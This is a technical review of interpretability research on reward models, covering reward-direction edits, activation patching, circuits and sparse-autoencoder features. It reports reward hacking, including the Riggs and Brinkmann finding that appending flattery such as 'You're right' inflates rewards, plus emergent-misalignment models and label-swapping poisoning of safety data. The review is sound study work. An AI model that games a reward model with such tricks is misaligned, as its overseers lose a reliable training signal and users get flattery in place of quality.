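Whether it is depends on the layer at which the library added the vectors. The default is the final layer, and Nadaf's instructions for reproducing the results call the function that runs the default analysis. After the final layer, only the normalisation and the head remain. Leaving the normalisation aside for a moment,

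w_r · (h + αv) + b = r + α (w_r · v) = r + α |w_r| cos(v, w_r)

where |w_r| is the length of w_r. This is a straight line in α for any vector v, including a random one, and its slope is always the cosine times the same constant. The normalisation divides that constant by ρ and bends the line a little, but hardly at all if αv is short compared with h. The nearly constant ratios for Skywork are what this formula predicts. The slopes therefore add almost nothing to the cosines, and the straight lines aren't evidence about how the model represents agreement. Adding the vectors at a middle layer would be a real test, because the later layers could then ignore or distort them.

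ArmoRM's ratios vary by a factor of two. That fits its design, since the cosines use the average of the 19 vectors while the recorded reward presumably depends on the gate.

Skywork's cosines are well above chance, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 with w_r. But the confidence and hedging vectors both point towards higher reward, even though confidence and hedging are near opposites. When Nadaf scored matched answers directly, Skywork gave the confident ones lower rewards than the hedged ones, though this test used only two pairs. All six vectors may share some other quality, such as coming from fuller or better-written answers. Subtracting the average of the six vectors from each of them and recomputing the cosines could test this.

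### Editing the reward direction

If a direction in the final vector makes a reward model prefer bad answers, changing w_r's component along that direction should weaken that preference. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tests this change, which requires no training, on eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters.

They also built RewardHackBench, the test that *RewardExplainer* used. It has 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a hacked one, in 13 subcategories. Most concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys drafted or revised the good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to introduce a single flaw, such as an invented court case or the removal of a necessary caveat, while keeping the length and structure. The remaining pairs come from an existing benchmark.

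For each reward model, HARVE targets the three or four legal subcategories with the worst results on a small training set. Within each, it keeps only the pairs that fool the model, meaning those in which the hacked answer scores higher. It averages the difference between the final vectors, hacked minus good, and scales the average to length 1. The resulting directions span a subspace. A standard matrix factorisation gives perpendicular axes for it, and from these one gets the matrix P, which projects any vector onto the subspace. The new reward direction is

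w_new = w_r − α P w_r

With α = 1, the edit removes the part of w_r that lies in the subspace. For instance, if w_r is (2, 3) and the subspace is the first axis, the result is (0, 3). With α = 1.25, the result is (−0.5, 3), so the model penalises the feature along the first axis that it used to reward.

The table shows how often each model preferred the good answer on held-out pairs from the targeted subcategories. "Fine-tuned" is the better of two models that Liu and colleagues trained on the same hacked pairs mixed with ordinary ones. The last two columns show the percentage-point change from the edit on the other subcategories and on the hard part of RM-Bench, which covers chat, code, mathematics and safety.

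| Reward model | α | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited | Other subcategories | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2% | 58.4% | 85.5% | +4.4 | +5.1 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9% | 62.5% | 78.9% | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| GRM, 3B | 1.25 | 46.5% | 54.3% | 82.9% | −0.4 | +3.6 |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 1.25 | 75.1% | 76.9% | 92.4% | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 2.50 | 67.9% | 84.5% | 90.3% | +4.2 | +20.7 |
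| FsfairX, 8B | 1.75 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 87.0% | +0.9 | +3.9 |
| Skywork, 8B | 1.10 | 65.9% | 73.6% | 84.4% | −1.6 | +6.5 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 1.60 | 73.2% | 75.4% | 88.4% | −1.9 | +1.1 |

The average gain on the targeted subcategories is 24 points, although the text of the paper gives 21.1. Either is large for an edit to one vector, especially since each direction came from only 3 to 20 fooled pairs. The text also reports improvements on the other subcategories for all eight models, but three of them declined.

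RM-Bench is not a fully independent test, because Liu and colleagues took its results into account when they chose α. RM-Mistral alone accounts for about half of the average improvement on RM-Bench. The averages also include some losses. GRM's score on chat rose from 31.8% to 64.3%, but its score on mathematics fell from 36.2% to 28.9%.

### What a successful edit shows

Every α in the table is greater than 1, and a short calculation suggests why. Let d be the average difference between hacked and good vectors over the fooled training pairs of one subcategory. The original model favours the hacked answers in these pairs by w_r · d on average, which must be positive because of how the pairs were selected. Since d lies in the subspace, Pd = d, and after the edit the average becomes

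w_new · d = (1 − α) w_r · d

If the hacked answers had led by 0.8 on average, α = 1 would produce a tie and α = 1.25 would put the good answers ahead by 0.2. Removing the direction completely only brings the average fooled pair to a tie, so HARVE has to reverse the preference for the good answers to score higher on average.

The selection also guarantees that hacking directions computed from only the fooled pairs have a positive average cosine with w_r, because these are by definition the pairs whose difference points along w_r. Liu and colleagues report an average cosine of −0.05 for all training pairs and 0.24 for only the fooled ones. They offer this as support for their method, concluding that the fooled pairs better isolate what the model rewards in hacked answers.

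The held-out results support a narrower claim than the explanation behind the method. They show that the final vector contains information that separates hacked from good answers of these kinds, and that w_r used it poorly. An edit with α above 1 in effect adds a penalty from a small hacking detector, which could help even if the model originally scored the hacked answers higher for other reasons.

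It is also unclear what the directions represent. They overlap with a direction for longer and more elaborate writing, with an average cosine of 0.40. Removing only this style component changed the results on the targeted subcategories by −0.8 points, removing only the rest by +5.3, and removing the full directions by +16.7. Liu and colleagues infer that hacking arises from several directions interacting, but directions can't interact in a linear head. Removing a mixture of two directions is a different edit from removing either one, so the gains need not add up. Liu and colleagues also didn't train a chatbot with an edited reward model, and such a chatbot might have found new ways to earn undeserved rewards.

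Fein and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they mostly used α = 1. They removed directions from the final vector instead of from w_r, but for a linear head the two are identical. If p has length 1, then

w_r · (h − (p · h) p) = (w_r − (w_r · p) p) · h

They computed p from pairs that differ in one respect, such as two correct solutions to the same mathematics problem, one concise and one wordy. In an older reward model that favoured long answers, removing the length direction cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 on a benchmark unlike the data used to find that direction. Across five models, average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, their average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

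Raising α above 1 could do harm. In one test, Fein and colleagues paired answers with statements of low, medium or high confidence, and measured the correlation between the confidence level the model preferred and whether the answer was correct. For one Skywork model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5.

Removing a direction did not work for agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favored the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or making other tradeoffs. They conclude that the direction for agreement overlaps with useful signals. Nadaf's agreement vector had the highest cosine of the six on Skywork, but the cosine doesn't show whether that alignment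 comes from agreement with users who are right or with users who are wrong.

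## Activation patching and circuits with a single output

Activation patching includes a part's effects through later layers, which its projection onto the reward direction leaves out. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs of a model. The first run processes a clean input, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second processes a corrupted input, "The Colosseum is in". The third processes the corrupted input again with one part's activation replaced by the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", the part matters for the answer.

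### Measuring a patch with one number

For a language model, we usually measure the logit difference between two answers, here "Paris" and "Rome", as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends. For a reward model, we can measure the reward itself instead. Nadaf points out that a preference pair already supplies the two inputs, with the preferred response as the clean one and the rejected response as the corrupted one. The corrupted and patched runs process the same text, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels the prompt's arbitrary offset.

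This choice of inputs can't show how the model processes the prompt. The prompt's tokens can't attend to the response, so their activations are the same for both responses, and copying them from one run to the other changes nothing. Researchers have to change the prompt to study its effect, and then the offset no longer cancels between the two inputs.

Some studies measure a patch's effect by KL divergence, the difference between two probability distributions. This does not work for a reward model, because the softmax of a single score is always 1 and the divergence is therefore always zero. A safety classifier does have a distribution, over "harmful" and "safe", but a single logit determines it, so the divergence adds no information beyond the clean and patched logits. It also hides the direction of the change. If the clean probability is 0.5, patched probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 both give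 a divergence of 0.51.

KL divergence can warn researchers that a patch has made a language model produce nonsense. It compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary, so it rises even if the model still favors "Paris" over "Rome" by the usual margin. This warning is unavailable for a reward model, which returns only one number that can look ordinary even when the model's internal state is nonsensical.

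### When the recovery ratio misleads

Researchers usually report a patch's effect as a share of the gap between the two inputs:

recovery = (r_patched − r_corrupt) / (r_clean − r_corrupt)

If the preferred response scores 2.0, the rejected one 0.5 and the patched run 1.4, the recovery is (1.4 − 0.5) / (2.0 − 0.5) = 0.6. Adding a constant to all rewards or doubling them leaves this ratio unchanged, so researchers can compare recovery across reward models with different scales.

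The ratio becomes unstable when the two responses have nearly equal rewards. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used a similar ratio in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* to compare three fine-tuned language models, and its values for single prompts ranged from 0.02 to 2.73. The highest value came from a prompt with a denominator of about 0.02, and copying activations from a different model gave 0.11 on the same prompt. They excluded prompts with a denominator of 0.01 or less and used the raw scores as their main measure.

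Another remedy is to divide by the average gap over a dataset, as *A Implies B* (2024) does in a study of logical reasoning. Suppose a patch moves the reward by 1.0 on a pair with a gap of 2.0, and by 0.06 on a pair with a gap of 0.02. The two ratios, 0.5 and 3, average 1.75, while dividing the average movement by the average gap gives 0.52. The choice would matter a lot for ArmoRM, whose correctness pairs have nearly equal rewards.

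A recovery of 1 can also be a coincidence. Suppose the clean answer gives the right year for the fall of the Berlin Wall and the corrupted answer gives a wrong one. Copying one part's activations might raise the reward by 3 because the model now represents the right year, and lower it by 1.5 because the right year contradicts the rest of the text. The reward would go from 0.5 to 2.0, the same as the clean score, although the network is in a state it never reaches on the clean answer.

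Researchers can't detect this from the reward alone, because the reward fixes only one component of a final vector with thousands of entries. Comparing the whole patched vector with the clean one would help. For ArmoRM, researchers could also compare the 19 objective scores, since two changes are unlikely to cancel in all of them.

Nadaf's library has a check for abnormal states, but it may not catch this case. It compares each patched activation with the usual range for that part of the model, whereas a copied activation comes from a real response and is unusual only in combination with its new surroundings. The default threshold also looks far too low. The library flags any activation whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which accounts for the normal spread in every direction, is more than 2. For a vector of 4,096 entries, a normal activation's typical distance is √4096 = 64.

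### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

Patching can go in two directions. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the score. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the part is necessary to maintain the score. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two are not symmetric.

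Suppose a reward model adds 1.5 points to an answer that cites a source. The clean answer cites one and scores 2.0, and the corrupted answer doesn't and scores 0.5. Two attention heads, A and B, are involved. (Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel.) The model might need both heads, if A detects the citation and B checks that it fits the claim. Or either head might be enough, if both only detect citations.

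| The bonus requires | Reward after noising A alone (from 2.0) | Reward after denoising A alone (from 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either A or B | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Only noising reveals head A in the first case, and only denoising reveals it in the second, so anyone who runs just one of the two can overlook a component that affects the output.

Real networks often resemble the second case, because some heads take over when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. With that much backup, a head that normally adds 1 point would appear to add 0.3. Denoising can also mislead, because a late part's clean activation already contains the results of earlier layers. Restoring that activation can restore the reward even if the decisive computation happened much earlier.

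### Attribution against patching in two reward models

Nadaf used patching to test whether a part's attribution (its projection onto the reward direction) predicts its causal importance. The test took the first preference pair for each of three qualities and applied noising to all 64 parts of Skywork and ArmoRM, 32 attention parts and 32 MLPs. Nadaf then ranked the parts by the size of their attribution and by the size of their patching effect, and correlated the two rankings:

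| Pair | Skywork | p-value | ArmoRM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | 0.0002 | −0.282 | 0.024 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.042 | +0.125 | 0.325 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.598 | +0.075 | 0.556 |
| Mean | −0.256 | | −0.027 | |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but the late MLPs had patching effects near zero. The first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention part (6.09) had the largest patching effects. On the correctness pair, the largest patching effects were in the middle of the network, in the attention parts of the twelfth, tenth and fifteenth layers (15.75, 13.94 and 13.03).

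Nadaf concludes that attribution doesn't predict causal importance. The proposed reason is redundancy, since parallel paths can compensate for a damaged late MLP, while nothing can compensate for a damaged early layer. The general warning against reading attributions as causes is sound, but this experiment supports it less than the correlations suggest.

### Direct and total effects

Attribution measures a part's direct effect on the reward, while patching measures its total effect. The direct effect is the change in reward that comes from the part's own term in the sum, with every other part's output held fixed. The total effect also includes the change in reward caused by later parts responding to that part's output. Suppose an early MLP adds 0.1 to the reward directly, and a late MLP takes its output as input and adds 3 more as a result. The early MLP has a direct effect of 0.1 and a total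 effect of 3.1. An early part can therefore have a small attribution and a large patching effect without any contradiction.

The late MLPs are harder to explain this way. Only the normalisation and the scalar head come after the last MLP, so no later part can compensate for a change in its output, and its direct and total effects are the same apart from the normalisation. Replacing its output at the last token with that from the last token of the rejected response should therefore move the reward by about 5.6 points, not nearly zero.

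The likely cause is the way the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter text. If the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200, the last 100 positions keep their original activations. The head reads only the last position, so patching the last MLP would have exactly zero effect in any reward model. Patching an early layer would still have a large effect, because later attention carries the altered activations forward to the last token. If the rejected response is longer, the last token receives an activation from the middle of that response, which is no better. Nadaf doesn't report the lengths, but this copying method alone could produce much of the negative correlation.

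The large effects in early layers also need cautious interpretation. The first MLP's output depends mostly on the words at each position, so replacing it at every position largely swaps one text for another while leaving the original embeddings in place. Zhang and Nanda excluded the first three layers from one experiment because GPT-2's first MLP strongly affects the output whatever the task. In Skywork, replacing the first MLP's output moved the reward by 30.31 points, although the rewards within its helpfulness pairs differ by only 6.4 points on average. Patched outputs usually fall between those of the two original runs, so a change this large suggests that the patch created an abnormal mixture of the two responses.

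The sample is also very small, since each correlation comes from one pair, as Nadaf acknowledges. The p-values treat the 64 parts as independent observations, though they all belong to one network processing the same two texts, and they don't measure how much the correlation would vary between pairs. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary correlation was +0.42 but the rank correlation was only +0.125, probably because a few parts with extreme values raised the ordinary correlation.

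### A fairer comparison

A better test would use pairs of equal length that differ in one respect, such as one sentence that dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1989 and another that dates it to 1979. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacements of this kind because both inputs then resemble ordinary text. Every position in one response would have a counterpart in the other, and all activations before the year would be identical.

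Researchers could then measure direct and total effects separately. Path patching changes what one part passes to another, so applying it only between each part and the head isolates that part's direct effect. With the normalisation held fixed, this effect should match the part's attribution exactly, which makes it a useful check on the code. It is still unknown how far the total effects differ from the direct ones, and whether they differ in the same way across hundreds of pairs. The test should include both noising and denoising, and the uncertainty should be estimated by resampling pairs rather than parts.

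Cost is an obstacle, since patching all 64 parts took Nadaf about 30 minutes per pair. The 600 pairs for helpfulness, correctness and safety would take 300 hours for each reward model. Attribution patching is much cheaper. It estimates the effect of replacing an activation a as

(a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∇_a r

which requires two forward passes and one backward pass for all the parts together. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applied it to a single number, the projection of a layer's activations onto one feature's direction, so the method doesn't depend on a vocabulary. Because the gradient includes the paths through later layers, it estimates total effects. For the last MLP, the gradient is just the reward direction divided by the normalisation, and the estimate reduces to ordinary attribution.

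### Neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) ran the broadest causal study of reward models so far, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models, based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on preferences about helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. In each model, they selected the 10% of neurons (single units inside the MLPs) with the highest average activation on the relevant data and set those neurons to zero.

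In the harmlessness models, this lowered average accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 12 points and slightly raised accuracy on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 5 points. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that the neurons promote one goal and often suppress the other.

A simpler explanation, consistent with the separate tests, is that the ablation made the scores less informative. Before the ablation, the harmlessness models preferred refusals almost everywhere. They were right on 95.8% of one set of dangerous requests, but on only 5.8% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. After the ablation, they were right on 71.9% and 32.8%. Accuracy moved closer to 50% on all eight harmlessness tests, as it would if the scores had become less informative. The rewards also became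 more concentrated around zero.

Removing the selected neurons did more damage than removing random ones, so the selected neurons do matter. But Tanwar and Atanasova chose them for their high activation, and setting a highly active neuron to zero changes the network more than doing the same to a less active one. Random neurons with the same average activation would be a stronger control.

Some neurons were selected in both kinds of model. Removing these from the models trained on both goals lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Removing the neurons selected for only one goal lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is probably about twice as large as either single-goal group, but that alone would hardly explain such a difference.

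Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the shared neurons serve the two goals in compatible ways by copying those neurons' activations from each single-goal model into the mixed one. They scored a test +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.50, against +0.38 for random neurons, which suggests a conflict. On helpfulness tests, it was −0.04 against +0.09, which is little evidence of conflict or compatibility.

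### Circuit-Aware Reward Training

These results concern groups of neurons. A circuit would also show how the parts work together to compute a score. The best-known proposal for finding circuits in reward models, *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025), contains no experiments. Liu suggests that reward models process rare kinds of preferences in separate circuits. These circuits would score unreliably because they are trained on few examples, and a chatbot in training could learn to exploit them.

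The paper proposes to find such circuits by selecting neurons that are more active on rare inputs, grouping those that tend to be active together, and confirming their role by patching. Developers would then generate training data that activates the weak circuits, or penalise large variations in their activity. Liu calls the work a position paper, and these steps are still a plan. The claim that reward models "develop distinct circuits for different preference domains" is a hypothesis based on an analogy with language models. Liu also states, without proof, a bound on the error for rare inputs. The bound grows with the number of specialised circuits.

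Some details of the procedure would need work before anyone could run it. The text describes a circuit as exploitable if it responds consistently to similar inputs, but under the vulnerability formula, consistency makes a circuit less vulnerable. The training loss for the new data compares each reward with a target value, but preference pairs supply only differences between rewards.

### What a credible reward circuit would have to show

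Work on language models suggests that claims about circuits need strong evidence. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and tested whether each circuit was specific to its task. Circuits made up of attention heads and whole MLPs usually weren't. With their main method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made up of individual neurons were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but they varied greatly between examples. Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

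A supposed safety circuit in a reward model should affect safety pairs much more than correctness pairs. Tanwar and Atanasova's results allow a rough version of this test. In the mixed models, removing the helpfulness-only neurons lowered performance on helpfulness tests by 0.83 points, and removing the harmlessness-only neurons lowered it by 0.76. By this standard, the helpfulness-only neurons are hardly specific to helpfulness.

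The circuit found also depends on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani compared two fast approximations to patching, and their scores for the same parts correlated at only 0.36. The circuits the two methods found for one task overlapped by 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between circuits that a single method found for two different tasks. If only one method finds a reward circuit, the result may be due more to the method than to the model.

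Circuits that look different can also do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. The same tests did detect a difference in a separate task built to require two different mechanisms.

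This matters for Liu's hypothesis because finding different neurons for rare and common preferences wouldn't establish separate mechanisms unless each circuit also failed on the other kind of preference. The test must keep only the circuit's own connections. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the selected parts, as many studies do, the circuits' accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points.

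The opposite mistake is to average several mechanisms into one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods return a single circuit for a dataset and so assume that one mechanism performs the task. That assumption is doubtful for "helpfulness". A reward model may use different mechanisms to score code and condolences, and a component that raises the reward for one and lowers it for the other could have an average effect near zero.

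Haseeb and Tahir's study is the closest to a template for tracing circuits with a single output, because it measures effects along one internal direction instead of on a choice between words. They fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter language model on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which made them give harmful answers on unrelated topics too. For each version, they computed a direction by averaging the difference between the activations on harmful and harmless answers. They then copied one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original, and ranked the heads by how far each moved the activations towards that direction.

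Three heads were among the top five in all three versions. To see whether the top five affected behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced their outputs with those of the original model and let the fine-tuned model write new answers. They did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows the share of harmful answers:

| Fine-tuned on | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
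|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly matter, though the test used only nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir don't claim to have found a complete or minimal circuit. On a separate set of prompts, copying all five heads into the original model closed about a fifth to a half of the gap along the direction.

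The first step is easier with a reward model because training supplies the direction and a patched run can continue to the reward. The controls would carry over almost unchanged. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) adds a useful control, which copies activations from an input that follows the same rule but contains different words. For a reward model, the source could be a correct answer to another question, which would test whether a patch transfers correctness or only particular words.

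The pairs used to find a circuit should also be separate from those used to test it. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) uses separate sets of prompts for scoring parts, removing them and verifying the result. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), one attention head accounted for 37% to 54% of a change in a single internal score, depending on the size of the model. On 60 responses not used to rank the heads, the range was 37% to 56%. Such percentages can't be added across heads, so a list of strong heads doesn't show how much of the computation a circuit covers. To measure that, researchers would have to patch everything outside the circuit at once, on varied new pairs, and check whether the reward differences remain.

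## Sparse features in reward models

Single neurons are awkward units for tracing a circuit because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are meant to be better units because each ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as an apology or a web address. IR3 used these features to study reward hacking.

A scalar head makes sparse features convenient because it converts each one into a number of reward points. It is less certain that those points explain the reward, because the dictionary never captures all of the model's activations, and a language model usually names the features after reading a few examples.

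### From features to points

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation h and computes one number z_i for each feature. The decoder uses these numbers to build an approximate copy of h:

ĥ = m + Σ_i z_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i and m is a constant vector. For activations with 4,096 entries, the dictionary may hold 131,072 features, but typically only a few dozen to a few hundred of the z_i are above zero at any token. Some designs keep the K largest values and set the rest to zero, while others penalise large values during training. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ, without specifying which concepts the features should represent.

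Write ε for the error h − ĥ, and suppose that h is the vector that enters the scalar head. Substituting the sum into r = w_r · h + b gives

r = (b + w_r · m) + Σ_i z_i (w_r · d_i) + w_r · ε

The bracket is the same for every response, so it cancels in a comparison. The projection w_r · d_i is the number of points that one unit of feature i is worth. The last term is the part of the reward that the features miss. In this example, two answers to the same prompt activate three features, and the constant is zero:

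| | Points per unit | Activation in A | Points for A | Activation in B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Cites a source | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Repetition | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum of features | | | 2.5 | | 1.5 |
| Error term | | | −0.9 | | +0.4 |
| Reward | | | 1.6 | | 1.9 |

Based on the features alone, response A would score one point higher than response B because it is more direct. But the reward model scores B 0.3 points higher, entirely because of the error terms.

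The usual measures of an autoencoder's quality don't rule this out, because they count errors in all directions equally. Suppose h has length 20, w_r has length 3, and the copy leaves out 1% of the squared length of h, so the error has length 2. An error in a random direction in the 4,096-dimensional space typically changes the reward by about 0.1, but an error along w_r changes it by 6. The remedy is to compute the reward from both h and ĥ and report the difference.

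### Features from a middle layer

The formula, including its error term, is exact only for features of the vector that enters a linear head. If the autoencoder reads the residual stream before the final normalisation, we divide every term except b by the same ρ as before. For a middle layer, the projection w_r · d_i gives only a feature's direct effect. Researchers can estimate the total effect with attribution patching, as z_i (d_i · ∇_h r), or measure it by removing the feature and running the rest of the network.

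The studies of finished reward models below all use the second setting, with features from before the last layer. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much copying alone changes the score of a Skywork reward model. They took autoencoders that other researchers had trained on its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and replaced the activations of one layer at a time with the autoencoders' copies. In the first ten layers, this changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average. The copies were much worse in later layers, probably because preference training had changed those layers most.

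A shift of one point is small compared with the average gaps of 4.5 to 9.4 points that Nadaf found between paired responses on a Skywork model. It could still reverse a close comparison if the two scores shift by different amounts.

### A bad answer built from features

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, did an early analysis of this kind on a 7-billion-parameter reward model based on GPT-J, an older open language model. They trained autoencoders on six layers, with about 32,000 features each, and selected the 2,000 HH-RLHF pairs with the largest reward differences. They used attribution patching to shortlist 300 features, then removed these one at a time to measure the actual change in reward.

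One feature activated on "I don't know". Removing it raised the reward of one preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response unchanged, because the feature wasn't active there. Other features lowered the reward for repeated text and for pieces of web addresses. A made-up address received a lower reward than an irrelevant fact about Paris.

Riggs and Brinkmann then used the features to write responses that scored well without deserving it. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to "France's capital is Paris" raised its reward considerably, as did telling the user "You're right" and admitting to a mistake. The second trick also worked on questions about Mark Twain, whales and planets. These tests are good evidence that the features affect the reward, because the researchers predicted the effect of a new text before measuring it. Features for film titles and famous names didn't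 lead to successful tricks.

Removing the features usually closed only part of the gap in reward. For web addresses, a gap remained even after Riggs and Brinkmann removed the five strongest features, so something else in the model also penalised these answers. The autoencoders for later layers were harder to interpret and reconstructed their activations less accurately. This is a problem because the exact formula needs features from the very end of the network.

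A commenter on the post asked whether reading high-scoring examples and editing them would have led to the same discoveries. Riggs replied that features also help show when an edit has changed something unintended, such as the punctuation at the end of a sentence. Another commenter counted strings in the training data and found that web addresses with "https://" appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred response in 199, which suggests that the penalty came from this imbalance.

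### Suppressing features for formatting

Sun and colleagues used features to reduce reward models' bias toward Markdown, the markup that produces headings and bold text. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted and one plain, and looked for features that were consistently more active in the formatted version. Most were in the first few layers. They set ten of these features to zero while the reward model scored new texts.

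In RM-Bench, the wrong answer has the better formatting in hard pairs, and the right answer has it in easy pairs. Across six reward models, the edit raised accuracy by 7.3 points on hard pairs but lowered it by 5.1 points on easy pairs and 1.0 point on pairs with equal formatting. Overall accuracy rose by less than half a point, so the edit mostly removed a formatting shortcut that had helped about as often as it hurt.

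Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations, which reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. They conclude that sparse features are necessary for this kind of edit. But this method subtracts the same vector from every text. At a linear head, that would lower both rewards equally and change no preference, so it isn't a natural way to remove a bias. A stronger baseline would remove only each activation's component along that direction, as Fein and colleagues did for length.

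The ten features found in the Skywork model also affected other reward models built on Llama, but their effects differed between models. In the Tulu model, suppressing them raised accuracy on hard pairs from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered it on easy pairs from 91.9% to 54.2%.

A feature can also accompany an error without causing it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) had GPT-4o reword pairs of responses, keeping their meaning, until a reward model reversed its preference. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model, a small classifier using sparse features distinguished the reversed pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy, against 50.9% for one using the raw activations. When Claude did the rewording instead, the feature-based classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5%, so it had probably learned to recognize GPT-4o's style to some extent. Suppressing the suspicious features restored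 the right preference in only 29.5% of the reworded pairs, and a learned correction based on all features did so in 20.5%.

### Safety features and the training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for features related to safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, and an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from three quarters of the way through the network. For each feature, they added up its activation over all preferred responses (a⁺) and all rejected ones (a⁻), and computed

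s = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C)

The constant C, the average of a⁺ + a⁻ over all features, keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. If a⁺ is 300, a⁻ is 100 and C is 100, the score is 0.4. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for their relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 that got the top rating.

These features give each preference pair a safety score. It rises when the preferred response activates the features of safe behaviour more than the rejected one does, per token, and falls when the preferred response activates the features of unsafe behaviour more. To test the score, Shi and colleagues swapped the labels of the 5% of pairs that ranked highest and trained new reward models on the result. The table gives accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench:

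| How they chose the swapped pairs | 1B: safety | 1B: chat | 3B: safety | 3B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| By reward difference | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| By safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

The features thus identified pairs from which a model learns safety and little else. Ranking the pairs by GPT-4o mini's scores worked far less well. With 5% of the pairs swapped, the smaller model kept a safety accuracy of 91.9%, but its chat accuracy fell to 76.8%.

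Cleaning the data gave weaker results. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. This was the best of five removal rates, and the others raised accuracy by about a point or less. Swapping 0.5% of the labels at random also raised the smaller model's safety accuracy by 0.9 points, which suggests how much the results vary by chance.

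This cleaning may also remove useful pairs. In one of the paper's examples with a negative score, the prompt is "How can I poison the atmosphere in a story?" The preferred response gives writing advice, and the rejected one refuses because poisoning is harmful. Removing many pairs like this could teach a reward model to favour needless refusals.

Poisoning and cleaning test whether the features describe the training data. They don't show how the original reward model computes its score, because each test trains a new reward model, and Shi and colleagues chose the features by their activation, not by their effect on the reward. *What's In My Human Feedback?* uses sparse autoencoders to study preference data without a reward model.

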